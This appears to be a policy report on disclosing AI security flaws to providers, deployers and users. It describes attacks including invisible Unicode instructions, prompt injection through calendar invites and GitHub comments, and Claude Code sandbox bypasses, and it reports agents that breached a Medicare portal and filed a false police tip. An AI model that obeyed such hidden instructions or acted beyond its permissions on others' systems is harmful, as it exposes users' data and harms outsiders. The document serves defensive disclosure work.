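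CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own. If a shopper persuades a support assistant to write a phishing email, the shop may be embarrassed, but the shopper does not gain access to anyone's orders. There was therefore little reason to tell thousands of deployers in confidence. The public note could still have been more useful to them if, for example, it had recommended limiting an assistant to questions about the product it supports and checking its replies with a separate filter.

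### Whisper Leak

Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's reply, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Many services send the reply in small pieces as the model produces them, which creates a revealing pattern. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on these patterns to recognise questions on one topic, the legality of money laundering.

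The researchers tested 28 models and then projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the models, the projections suggest that an observer could identify 5–20% of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms. An internet provider or a government could use the same method to look for people discussing an illness or a protest. The projections are uncertain because real traffic would vary more than the test data.

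McDonald and Bar Or worked at Microsoft, whose security response centre helped them notify the other companies from June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August and Mistral in September. Microsoft was the last of the four to act, although its own staff had found the flaw, and changed the models on its Azure cloud in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never responded to repeated messages. The researchers published in November.

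The proportion of companies that acted is unclear. McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but their 28 models came from only 11 hosting companies, so the number may be a mistake. They also thank Meta, which was not one of the 11, for its help, so they probably contacted some companies whose services do not appear in their results. The four companies with named fixes would be 36% of 11 providers but 14% of 28.

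The companies that needed to act were those that ran the models, even if they had not trained them. The researchers tested DeepSeek's R1 on both DeepSeek's and Microsoft's servers, and DeepSeek could not have changed how Microsoft sent its replies. They also tested Meta's Llama models on servers run by two smaller companies, Groq and Lambda, which a list of model developers would have left out. The host can also affect how much leaks. GPT-4o mini was easier to monitor on OpenAI's service than on Microsoft's.

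The same may be true of application deployers. The support firm's server passes the model's reply to the shopper's browser, often one piece at a time. If the provider disguises only its own packets, an observer may still learn something from the connection between the server and the browser. The firm could reduce this risk by sending several pieces at once, or largely hide the pattern by waiting until the reply is complete. In the researchers' simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, though not for GPT-4o mini. Shoppers would see their answers slightly later.

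The researchers' account of the disclosure does not mention any deployers. Some could have protected their users during those five months if they had known. Telling them would also have revealed less than usual, because a related attack was already public. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites and online services, had described a defence against that attack in March 2024. The defence added random text to each piece of a reply to disguise the piece's length. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a similar defence only after the Whisper Leak reports, more than a year later. As in FIRST's example of the program for looking up internet addresses, one company's public defence was not enough to get its peers to adopt it.

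The defence was also incomplete. On one model that Microsoft hosted, random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably too small to matter with current techniques, but they expect attacks to improve. A deployer that handles medical or legal conversations might reasonably want the pieces grouped as well for extra protection.

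### How the disclosures compare

These cases are a poor guide to how often disclosure works. Researchers choose which disclosures to write about, and may prefer those that led to a fix. Suppose half of all disclosures succeed, and researchers write about 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Three-quarters of the published cases would then be successes. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers may be keener to complain in public when a company ignores their report.

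The finders wrote all of these accounts except CERT/CC's notes. They know what they sent and what replies they received, but see little of the work inside a company. Apple, for example, had repaired at least one device before it answered Trail of Bits. Conversely, all 19 suppliers in the Trojan Source paper acknowledged the report, but fewer than half promised a patch. A researcher deciding when to publish should therefore retest the products as well as count the replies.

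Most of the finders also had connections that others lack. Boucher's group could write to people it knew inside the companies, and McDonald and Bar Or had help from Microsoft's security staff. Someone without such connections has more reason to go to a coordinator early, as Trail of Bits did despite being well known.

The embargoes on Trojan Source and LeftoverLocals lasted until the planned date, unlike the one on the PHP flaws. Two successes are too few to show that lists of this size are safe.

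In the table, "downstream" means companies that build on the affected products.

| Case | Longest notice | Recipients before publication | Route | Known repairs or commitments | Downstream recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Source, 2021 | 99 days | 19 or 22 software suppliers, then 21 operating-system teams | Direct reports, CERT/CC and a private mailing list | Nine suppliers committed to a patch | Operating-system teams, with 14 days' notice |
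| LeftoverLocals, 2023–24 | 125 days | Seven chip makers, Khronos, Google, Microsoft and others | CERT/CC | Imagination released a fix; Apple and Qualcomm fixed some devices | Google, Microsoft and others |
| Model extraction, 2024 | No dates in the summary | All services the team knew to be vulnerable, and several others | Direct reports | OpenAI and Google changed their services | None named |
| VU#667211, 2025 | 50 days; 17 for X | Seven model providers | CERT/CC | Changes by vendors that the note does not name | None listed |
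| Whisper Leak, 2025 | About five months | 28 providers, by the researchers' count | The researchers and Microsoft's security response centre | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft made changes | None named |

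## Cases in which deployers or users were left out

The vendors in those cases mostly treated the reported flaw as something to fix. Other vendors, sometimes for good reasons, decide that the behaviour is not theirs to fix, or fix it and tell nobody. Deployers then learn about the flaw from the finder or the press, if at all.

### Invisible instructions

The invisible characters in Trojan Source misled people reading code, but others can carry whole instructions to a language model. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of 128 positions called tags. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) describes the block as a "ghost echo" of ASCII, the old set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The letter A, for example, has a counterpart that most screens don't display, but a model receives its number like any other and can often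 read it. Researchers call the technique ASCII smuggling. Someone could send the support assistant a document that appears to contain only a question about a parcel but also includes an invisible request for other people's addresses.

Microsoft had dealt with the problem in its Copilot assistant by August 2024. Two months later, Language Log reported that it was unclear whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were affected. The next year, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested several chatbots. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack.

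Markopoulos's notes, which vict0ni published as *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, describe a calendar invitation with hidden characters. The person who opens it sees an ordinary title such as "Meeting", but Gemini, which can read the person's calendar, also reads the hidden characters. An attacker can use this to pose as somebody else.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on September 18, 2025, but Google refused to address it, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. BGR quotes Google as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* says Google therefore considered the problem the end user's responsibility.

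Google is partly right, because an attacker could put the same lie in visible text and Gemini would probably repeat it. But a person can see that lie and distrust it. The end user is the only party who cannot see the hidden characters, so this responsibility is hard for them to carry out.

It is hard to tell from FireTail's results whether products built on the same models are safe, because FireTail tested finished chatbots. Claude's resistance might have come from its training, a filter in front of the model, or the chatbot's software. The support firm would inherit the training and perhaps the filter, but not the chatbot's software.

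A provider that removes tag characters before they reach the model protects every deployer, including those that don't know such characters exist. The filter needs an exception for a few emoji, such as the flags of Scotland and Wales, which use tag characters legitimately. If the provider leaves filtering to applications, every deployer has to learn that it needs a filter and then write the same few lines of code.

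A deployer left to discover a flaw on its own may have to do so more than once. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes text hidden inside an emoji, based on research by Paul Butler. Butler's original method uses invisible characters from outside the Unicode tag block, so a filter written in 2025 for tags alone would miss them. A provider may be entitled to leave filtering to its customers, but it should then tell them so plainly.

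### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

A larger dispute of the same kind concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. The support assistant might use it to reach the shop's order records. The assistant's software, called the client, connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers the tool. If both run on the same machine, the client can start the server by running a command listed in the client's settings, an arrangement known as STDIO.

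OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a vulnerability in the official MCP software kits that it calls critical. The kits run any command they receive, even one that does not start an MCP server. If an application lets strangers set that command, they can run commands of their choice on the application's machine. OX did this on six live platforms. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, and it found about 7,000 of them open to the public internet.

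OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a tool for the problem. Anthropic declined to change the design. In a reply quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, it wrote that it did not consider this "a valid security vulnerability", because the user must approve the change to the settings. LangChain, which makes software for building on models, replied that application authors must check input they do not trust. FastMCP and Cursor also called the behaviour intended. Google's Gemini CLI team regarded it as a known issue and planned no near-term fix.

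OX made these replies public. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic made no separate public statement. But the protocol's documents give much the same reasoning. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious server can already run any code because the user has started it, and that STDIO "is not a sandbox". Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients with one-click setup to show the user the full command and get approval before running it. It also recommends that they run servers in a restricted environment.

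Anthropic's position is reasonable but incomplete. Most programming languages have a function that runs any command, and people don't normally report it as a flaw. OX's own code examples distinguish the intended use, running a fixed command, from the "bad practice" of passing on whatever a user types.

The best evidence for OX's position is that many developers fell into the bad practice, and that taking precautions did little to help some of them. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, knew of the danger and allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed their filter in one step. A malicious web page could make Windsurf, a programming tool, change its own settings and run a command without further action from the user, so the approval that Anthropic relied on did not protect Windsurf's users.

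One of OX's proposals would have warned developers as well as protected them. Developers who wanted to run arbitrary commands would have had to switch on a setting labelled as unsafe, so they would have learned of the danger while writing the code, whether or not Anthropic knew they existed. However, some existing programs would have stopped working until somebody changed them. Anthropic instead updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, which helps only the developers who read the policy again.

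OX was therefore left to warn deployers itself, and it made more than 30 separate disclosures. It counted over 200 affected open-source projects, so it may have contacted only about one in seven of them directly. OX's table of ten affected products lists three as patched, one as carrying a warning and six as "reported". It also gives the same CVE identifier to two unrelated products, presumably by mistake. OX reported the flaw to the maintainers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool, on January 11, and they first acknowledged the report 66 days later, on March 18. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, as CERT/CC's guidance allows when a vendor declines to act, and Anthropic did not object.

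The protocol's security policy has a sensible procedure for shared flaws. Maintainers who receive a report about one official kit check whether the others have the same problem, and they try to release fixes and advisories together. The procedure could have suited OX's finding, which affected the kits for all ten supported programming languages, but it is for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had decided that the finding was not one. That decision determined who would write the fix and meant that no joint advisory would go out.

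Under a separate policy, the project does not accept vulnerability reports about its example servers, because they exist to teach developers and are not ready for real use. The policy gives fair warning to anyone who reads it, but people copy example code into products, as the faulty Android apps showed. Someone who finds a flaw in one of these examples has no official place to report it.

The major revision of the protocol released on July 28, 2026 removes some older risks but puts more responsibility on developers and operators, according to an Akamai analysis summarised in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). For example, the protocol no longer keeps track of sessions, so a server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back with later requests. The official guidance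 is that servers that require a login should not treat possession of the identifier as proof of who is asking. If the support firm overlooked this, one shopper might be able to open another's basket.

Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the four main software kits supported the revision by the end of its first day. A deployer could easily have adopted the revision before anyone on its staff had read about the new duties.

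Large organisations make these mistakes too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, lists five organisations that, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, repaired the same flaw in their own MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and an Indonesian city. The flaw was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something the attacker cannot reach directly, such as a page on a company's internal network. As in other horizontal cases, these repairs would not help a sixth organisation with the same flaw unless somebody told it about the problem.

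### The Copilot audit log

A vendor can acknowledge and fix a flaw without telling its customers. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that depended on the Microsoft 365 audit log, which records who has opened which files, when he found that some entries were missing. According to Korman's explanation in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot would do so, but the log would not show that it had opened the file. An employee about to join a competitor could read confidential files this way and leave no record. Entries could also go missing by accident, which is how Korman found the flaw.

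Korman reported the problem at once. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the fault. On August 2 Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full fix on August 17, and that Korman could publish the day after. It would not assign a CVE identifier, because customers did not have to install anything. Korman replied that this was not Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then gave a different reason, which was that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy, but disagrees with the policy. On a call on August 14, Microsoft confirmed that it had no plans to tell customers in any other way.

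This is Korman's account of Microsoft's reasons, and Microsoft might give a fuller one. But the first reason is often used to defend silence about hosted products, so it deserves an answer. Customers could not repair Copilot, and by August 18 they did not need to.

The repair made the log reliable from then on, but a hospital that used the log to show who had opened patients' files could still have gaps in earlier months. If it knew about the gaps, it could look for other records and reopen any investigation that had cleared someone because the log was empty. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the same behaviour about a year before, so the gaps may go back at least that far. heise online's *AI assistant* notes that companies use complete logs to detect leaks as well as to meet legal requirements.

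Microsoft's severity threshold is a poor test of whether customers need to know about a flaw. In June 2026, a different Copilot flaw did get an identifier. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how attackers could use a crafted link to steal emails and authentication codes before Microsoft patched the flaw. This flaw was critical, so the two decisions are consistent with the threshold. But a severity rating estimates how much harm an attack could do, and customers may have far more checking to do after a moderate flaw that damaged their records than after a critical one that nobody exploited.

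### Silent fixes in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a sandbox that limits which internet addresses its commands can reach. The security researcher Aonan Guan found two flaws in it. Because of the first, a user who entered an empty list of permitted addresses, meaning to block everything, allowed everything instead. The second let a forbidden address pass as a permitted one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Guan's warning that an attacker could combine the second flaw with a prompt injection to steal data. According to a copy of Guan's post, *Anthropic Claude Code sandbox bypass allows second data exfiltration exploit*, about 130 versions over five and a half months had at least one of the flaws.

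The empty-list flaw received a CVE identifier. But Guan complains, in a text reproduced in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, that the identifier was issued for the sandbox library and not for Claude Code. A user who searched the catalogue for the product's name could miss the flaw. The disguised-address flaw got no identifier. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, counts the fix for the disguised-address flaw as Anthropic's second silent fix of the sandbox in five months.

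Anthropic says it had found and fixed the disguised-address flaw before Guan's report arrived. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* adds that the fix appeared in a public code repository on March 27, 2026, and reached users in version 2.1.88 on March 31. This is a good answer to any suggestion that Anthropic ignored the problem, but the repository is less helpful to users because most of them do not read it, although attackers may.

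Guan says the fix came in a different version, 2.1.90, released on April 1. The two accounts differ by only a day, but someone who had pinned version 2.1.88 or 2.1.89 could not tell from them whether the sandbox worked. An advisory could have stated which version contained the fix.

Anthropic has published such advisories for other flaws in the same product. The notice in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) states that users with automatic updates already have the fix and advises everyone else to update. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) covers another escape from Claude Code's sandbox, published that July. Automatic updates are therefore not a convincing reason to withhold an advisory, since two sentences are enough to tell most users that they don't need to act.

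Guan also found an attack that could hijack agents from three companies. The agents work on code stored on GitHub, and the attack plants instructions in comments there. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan developed it with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The dates in the table come from VibeCodeHQ's *Comment and Control*, and the payments from a post by Kelly for the software company Waxell.

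| Company | What happened | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Received the report in October 2025 and paid in November | $100 |
| Google | Resolved the issue between October and November 2025 | Undisclosed |
| GitHub | Received the report in February 2026, dismissed it, then reopened it and paid in March | $500 |

VibeCodeHQ and Kelly both write that none of the three companies issued a CVE identifier or an advisory. Kelly points out that security scanners would therefore show nothing wrong at companies that had pinned an older version. Daily AI Bites' *AI Agent Security Crisis* quotes Guan as being certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Many security teams recommend pinning because it stops a hijacked update from installing itself, so these users were not necessarily careless.

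The companies could fairly object that a notice to "update to the latest version" might create false confidence, because no version of an agent is free of prompt injection. A better notice would include precautions that users could take on any version. VibeCodeHQ suggests limiting the passwords and permissions available to the agent, and not running it automatically on contributions from strangers. These steps would still be useful if the repair turned out to be partial.

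### Outsiders who heard late

People who never chose an AI product may also need to know what it has done. In two incidents from 2026, an agent did something to somebody else's system, and no researcher had reported a flaw and agreed to keep it private.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

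In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers a wider set of unintended actions on real websites and describes their impact as minimal. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

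When a company takes two months to report what its agent did, the remedy depends on the cause of the delay. The company needs better monitoring if it took eight weeks to notice and one day to report, but it needs a rule about when to report if it noticed within a day and then spent eight weeks deciding what to say.

The usual reasons for secrecy are weak in both cases. A private message to one government or police force is very unlikely to help an attacker. The agent's owner is also in a poor position to judge whether the effects were too small to mention. OpenAI could examine what its agent did, but the portal's operators knew which records were sensitive and could check whether anyone else had got in the same way. If the agent got in through an unknown weakness, OpenAI was in effect the finder of a vulnerability and the Australian government was the vendor, so OpenAI should have told the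 government first.

### Whether to tell people about a repaired flaw

Vendors' two main arguments for staying quiet after a repair are that customers don't need to do anything and that a notice may alarm people who can do nothing to protect themselves. Both arguments can be right. A large provider may correct hundreds of small faults a year, and customers who received a message about each would soon stop opening them. A shopper who reads that an assistant might have revealed some addresses, but that nobody knows whose, can do little except worry. Criminals also send fake breach notices, and real ones can make the fakes more believable.

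A provider can check whether its customers have "nothing to do." The claim is true only if every customer has the repair, including those that pinned a version, and no customer needs to look for past misuse. In the Copilot case, some customers did need to look for past misuse. With the coding agents, not every customer had the repair, and some may also have needed to do so. A user whose password leaked through the broken sandbox, for example, still has to change it after updating.

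The harm done by alarming people depends on how many of them get a notice they don't need. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, and each spends an hour reading and assessing a notice. If 1% still run the vulnerable version and 30% of those respond, the notice protects 30 customers and takes 10,000 hours, or about 333 hours for each customer protected. That may be acceptable if the flaw exposes customer records, but not if it makes a chatbot rude. If the provider writes only to the 100 customers on the old version, the total falls to 100 hours, or just over three for each customer protected.

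These figures are invented, but targeted notices are often practical. The provider of a hosted model has to know which version each request uses, so it can usually find the customers that have pinned an old one. A company that distributes software may not know who runs which version. It can publish an advisory instead, and scanners will filter it out for most customers without anyone having to review it.

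A notice about past misuse has to reach more people, because it concerns everyone who used the product while the flaw existed. The provider can sometimes check for misuse itself by searching its records for signs of the attack. If the records are complete and contain none, a short public entry may be enough. But for a leak like the support assistant's, only the support firm could tell which order lookups were improper, so it would need the dates and a description of what to look for.

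End users seldom have logs to search or versions to change, but if they are told about a flaw, they can stop using the assistant, type less into it, or distrust a message that quotes their order history. If a provider declines to repair a flaw such as Gemini's susceptibility to hidden text in calendar invitations, users also need to know that the assistant's description of an invitation may be false. Otherwise, they cannot meet the responsibility that Google assigned to them. Deployers may be reluctant to warn users because they could lose customers, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to deployers.

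If the flaw has been fixed and good records show that nobody used it, writing to every user would probably do more harm than good. Suppose instead that a shop has 5,000 customers, and its support firm's logs show that an attacker fetched 40 orders. The shop can write only to the people named in those orders. If the logs are incomplete, it has to choose between alarming all 5,000 customers and telling none of them, unless data breach law decides for it. The 40 orders may also name someone who was sent a present and has no account with the shop, so that warning may have to go by post.

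## Surveys of reporting channels and disclosure policies

A vendor cannot decide whom to warn about a flaw until somebody has reported it, and many AI companies offer no obvious way to report one. Companies also accept different kinds of report, ask for different details, and rarely pass reports on, which makes it hard for a researcher to notify everyone affected.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

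*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The companies came from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm whose lists businesses use when choosing software. The lists include model providers, generative AI applications, programming assistants and data science platforms. A company counted as an AI vendor if it built products with substantial AI capabilities, but not if it only put a chatbot on its website. The support firm would count and the shop with the support assistant would not, though a firm with a dozen employees is unlikely to appear on Gartner's lists.

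The team searched for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (a standard way for a website to publish its security contact), on platforms that manage reports and rewards for many companies, through search engines, and on the vendor's own site. They found 168 documents and sorted the text of each into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. They then divided what 48 vendors had written about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check the labels, two team members independently labelled 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

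About 40% of the vendors paid rewards for reports, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for the remaining 36%. They may have missed a few, but they reasonably expect that other researchers would miss those too.

Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies, and some did so to refuse reports about them. The travel site Tripadvisor was the first to mention them, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its reward programme. The table shows how often vendors accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

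| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors that took a position on prompt injection accepted it 71% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaking. These percentages come from 14 and 11 mentions, so a few policy changes could alter them considerably. At least 250 of the 264 vendors took no explicit position on prompt injection.

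Vendors gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar flaws from their bug bounties. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate faults that it can fix directly. Both companies offered other ways to report such problems, but OpenAI's did not pay, so a researcher may have to choose between getting paid and reaching the right team.

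The table suggests that the wording of a report can affect whether it is in scope. The researcher who found the support assistant's leak could accurately describe it as a prompt injection or as a way for one customer to read another's orders. The second description is much more likely to be in scope, so it is the better opening for the report to the support firm. The report to the model provider should start with the hidden instruction and use the leaked order as evidence of harm, because the provider could fairly reply that its model has no customers' orders in it.

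### Why deployers are harder to tell than model providers

Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three groups by their approach to AI flaws.

| Approach | Vendors | Typical members |
|---|---|---|
| Explain which AI reports they accept or where else to send them | 46 (17%) | Model providers |
| Accept reports but do not mention AI | 115 (44%) | Makers of generative AI applications |
| Refuse AI reports (7) or have no channel (96) | 103 (39%) | Data science platforms |

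About half of the model providers mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% lacked a reporting channel. At the other extreme, 68% of the data science platforms had no channel. Makers of generative AI applications usually had one but did not indicate whether they would accept reports about the model inside their product.

These differences matter more when a researcher has to notify many companies. If 8% of model providers have no channel, the chance that ten randomly chosen providers all have one is about 43%. For ten vendors chosen at random from the whole sample, the chance is about 1%. A researcher can realistically hope to reach every major model provider through its official channel, but will probably need another way to reach several deployers.

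A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that allowed an attacker to run code. Of the 115 vendors that didn't mention AI, 49 used outside platforms whose forms let a reporter select an AI category. A report is therefore still worth sending, but a researcher who doesn't know whether a company will treat a finding as a flaw can't easily plan an embargo around its response.

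Policies that don't mention AI also tend to include fewer commitments to researchers. Some commitment about response times appeared in 65% of policies that mentioned AI and 31% of the others. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, appeared in 67% and 18% respectively. Model providers are the vendors most likely to mention AI, so researchers who test finished products will more often lack legal protection. This is another reason to reproduce a flaw in one's own product before testing it on someone else's.

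The survey probably overstates how easy small deployers are to reach. Gartner's lists favour established products, and the team's preliminary look at smaller vendors that use ready-made AI components suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws. However, the survey's data end in August 2025, and policies change quickly. At least 20 companies changed what they said about AI in 2024 alone, and the bank Nubank described its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary. Anyone preparing a report should read the current policy, even if they reported to the same company a year ago.

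Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward relevant reports to their model provider or state which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Naming the service seems better, because the researcher can then write to both companies on the same day. Forwarding adds a delay and depends on someone at the application maker recognising that the fault is in the model. Forwarding would still help a shopper who has found something odd and will only write one message. Both arrangements send information to the model provider, but neither would alert other application makers that use the same model.

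### What the reporting forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues looked more closely at 12 reporting systems. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others include CERT/CC's form, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and several databases of AI incidents. One, from the OECD, is a framework that some governments use internally but is not yet a form open to the public.

The shortest form, which OpenAI uses for security reports, has 7 fields. The longest, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, has 53. A researcher who wanted to report the support assistant's hidden instruction to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would face four forms with a total of 49 to 68 fields, depending on the answers. About 30 are compulsory. Many of the fields cover the same facts in different words.

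Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. This matters to a deployer's employee who has found a flaw the company would prefer to keep quiet, though it is harder to get missing details from an anonymous reporter. Nine of the systems have some route to public disclosure.

Eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Three of these belong to model developers, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, and suspect that competition is the reason. A researcher who reports a flaw to one provider should therefore assume that no other provider will hear about it.

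All the forms except those from CERT/CC and Google also leave out a question that recipients consider critical, which is whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Without this information, a company might spend weeks on a careful repair when attackers can already read the details. A researcher who uses one of the other forms should put the planned publication date, and the names of everyone else who has been told, near the top of the description.

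Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from safety groups, coordinators, incident databases, reward platforms and policy organisations. Security researchers in the group tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who would have to act on the reports wanted more detail. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The consultation's list of participants has no category for companies that build products on other organisations' models. Google and Meta run applications, but unlike those companies, they can change the models inside them. Someone from a support firm might have asked how a company with no security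 team would receive these reports.

### How FLARE-AI delivers a report

FLARE-AI, the form that came out of this work, is meant to let a researcher send one report to everyone who needs it. In March 2025, before the consultation, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* had proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to pass standard reports to the affected parties. FLARE-AI automates much of that job and leaves the choice of recipients to the reporter.

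The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to specialist authorities and the report cannot be submitted in the usual way, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30.

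The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. If the file names a model, FLARE-AI can match the name to the model's developer and suggest suitable coordinators and databases. It can also convert the information into the format that each recipient uses. The reporter chooses among the suggested recipients and sends the report, or downloads it and sends it by hand.

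Reports can go to VINCE, CERT/CC's case system. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and its AI Security Incident Response Team then review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Integrators could include the support firm. A deployer is therefore most likely to enter the process at this review, but CERT/CC staff must first decide that the case deserves the effort and then work out which deployers are affected.

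A researcher can also reach the AI team without FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team takes reports through CERT/CC's ordinary form and covers all sorts of AI systems, but gives priority to critical infrastructure, defence and national security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team has been fully operational since October 2023 and focuses on AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. A shop's support assistant would presumably be a low priority, but a hidden instruction that works on several leading models might be a much higher one. A report to CERT/CC should therefore start with the models and use the shop as an example.

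FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on July 1, 2026. The launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), explains that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it and that delivery was not fully active. For the other recipients, the tool produced a list of names and a file to download. No announcement of full delivery seems to have followed by early December 2026. The research paper describes a finished design in which a reporter can choose from dozens of recipients, so someone who read only the paper could easily believe that a report had arrived when it hadn't. Until a recipient acknowledges the report, the researcher should also send it through that recipient's own channel.

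Even so, a downloaded report saves some work, because the researcher has to gather the facts only once. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Making reports so easy to send has drawbacks. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warns that reporting schemes can attract large numbers of minor complaints. If 100 trivial reports each went to 12 recipients, and each recipient spent 15 minutes on every report, the recipients would waste 300 hours in total. A longer list of recipients also makes a leak more likely, so the reporter should remove any suggested recipient who doesn't need to know yet.

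It is safer to leave public databases off the list of recipients until the embargo ends. FLARE-AI's design would give incident databases only the public information and developers the full technical details. But the tool may suggest a database before anyone has repaired the flaw, and the reporter may not know how soon the database would publish an entry.

### Who would hear about the support assistant's leak

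Suppose the researcher reports the hidden-instruction leak through a finished version of FLARE-AI. The tool treats the leak as a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it, no one is known to have done so, and no abuse material is involved. The researcher is then asked to name the affected AI system and can answer "unknown". But the tool can't suggest a provider without a model name, so the researcher would have to ask the support firm for the name first.

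If the firm supplies the name, the report could reach the following parties.

| Party | Would it hear through FLARE-AI? |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, if it has agreed to receive these reports |
| Rival model providers | If the reporter names their models or selects them, or if CERT/CC contacts them |
| CERT/CC | Yes, if the reporter selects it |
| Cloud reseller | Probably not, unless it is also a listed developer or CERT/CC contacts it |
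| The support firm | Not automatically; CERT/CC might contact it |
| Other deployers of the same model | Not automatically; CERT/CC or the provider might contact them |
| The shop | Only if the support firm tells it |
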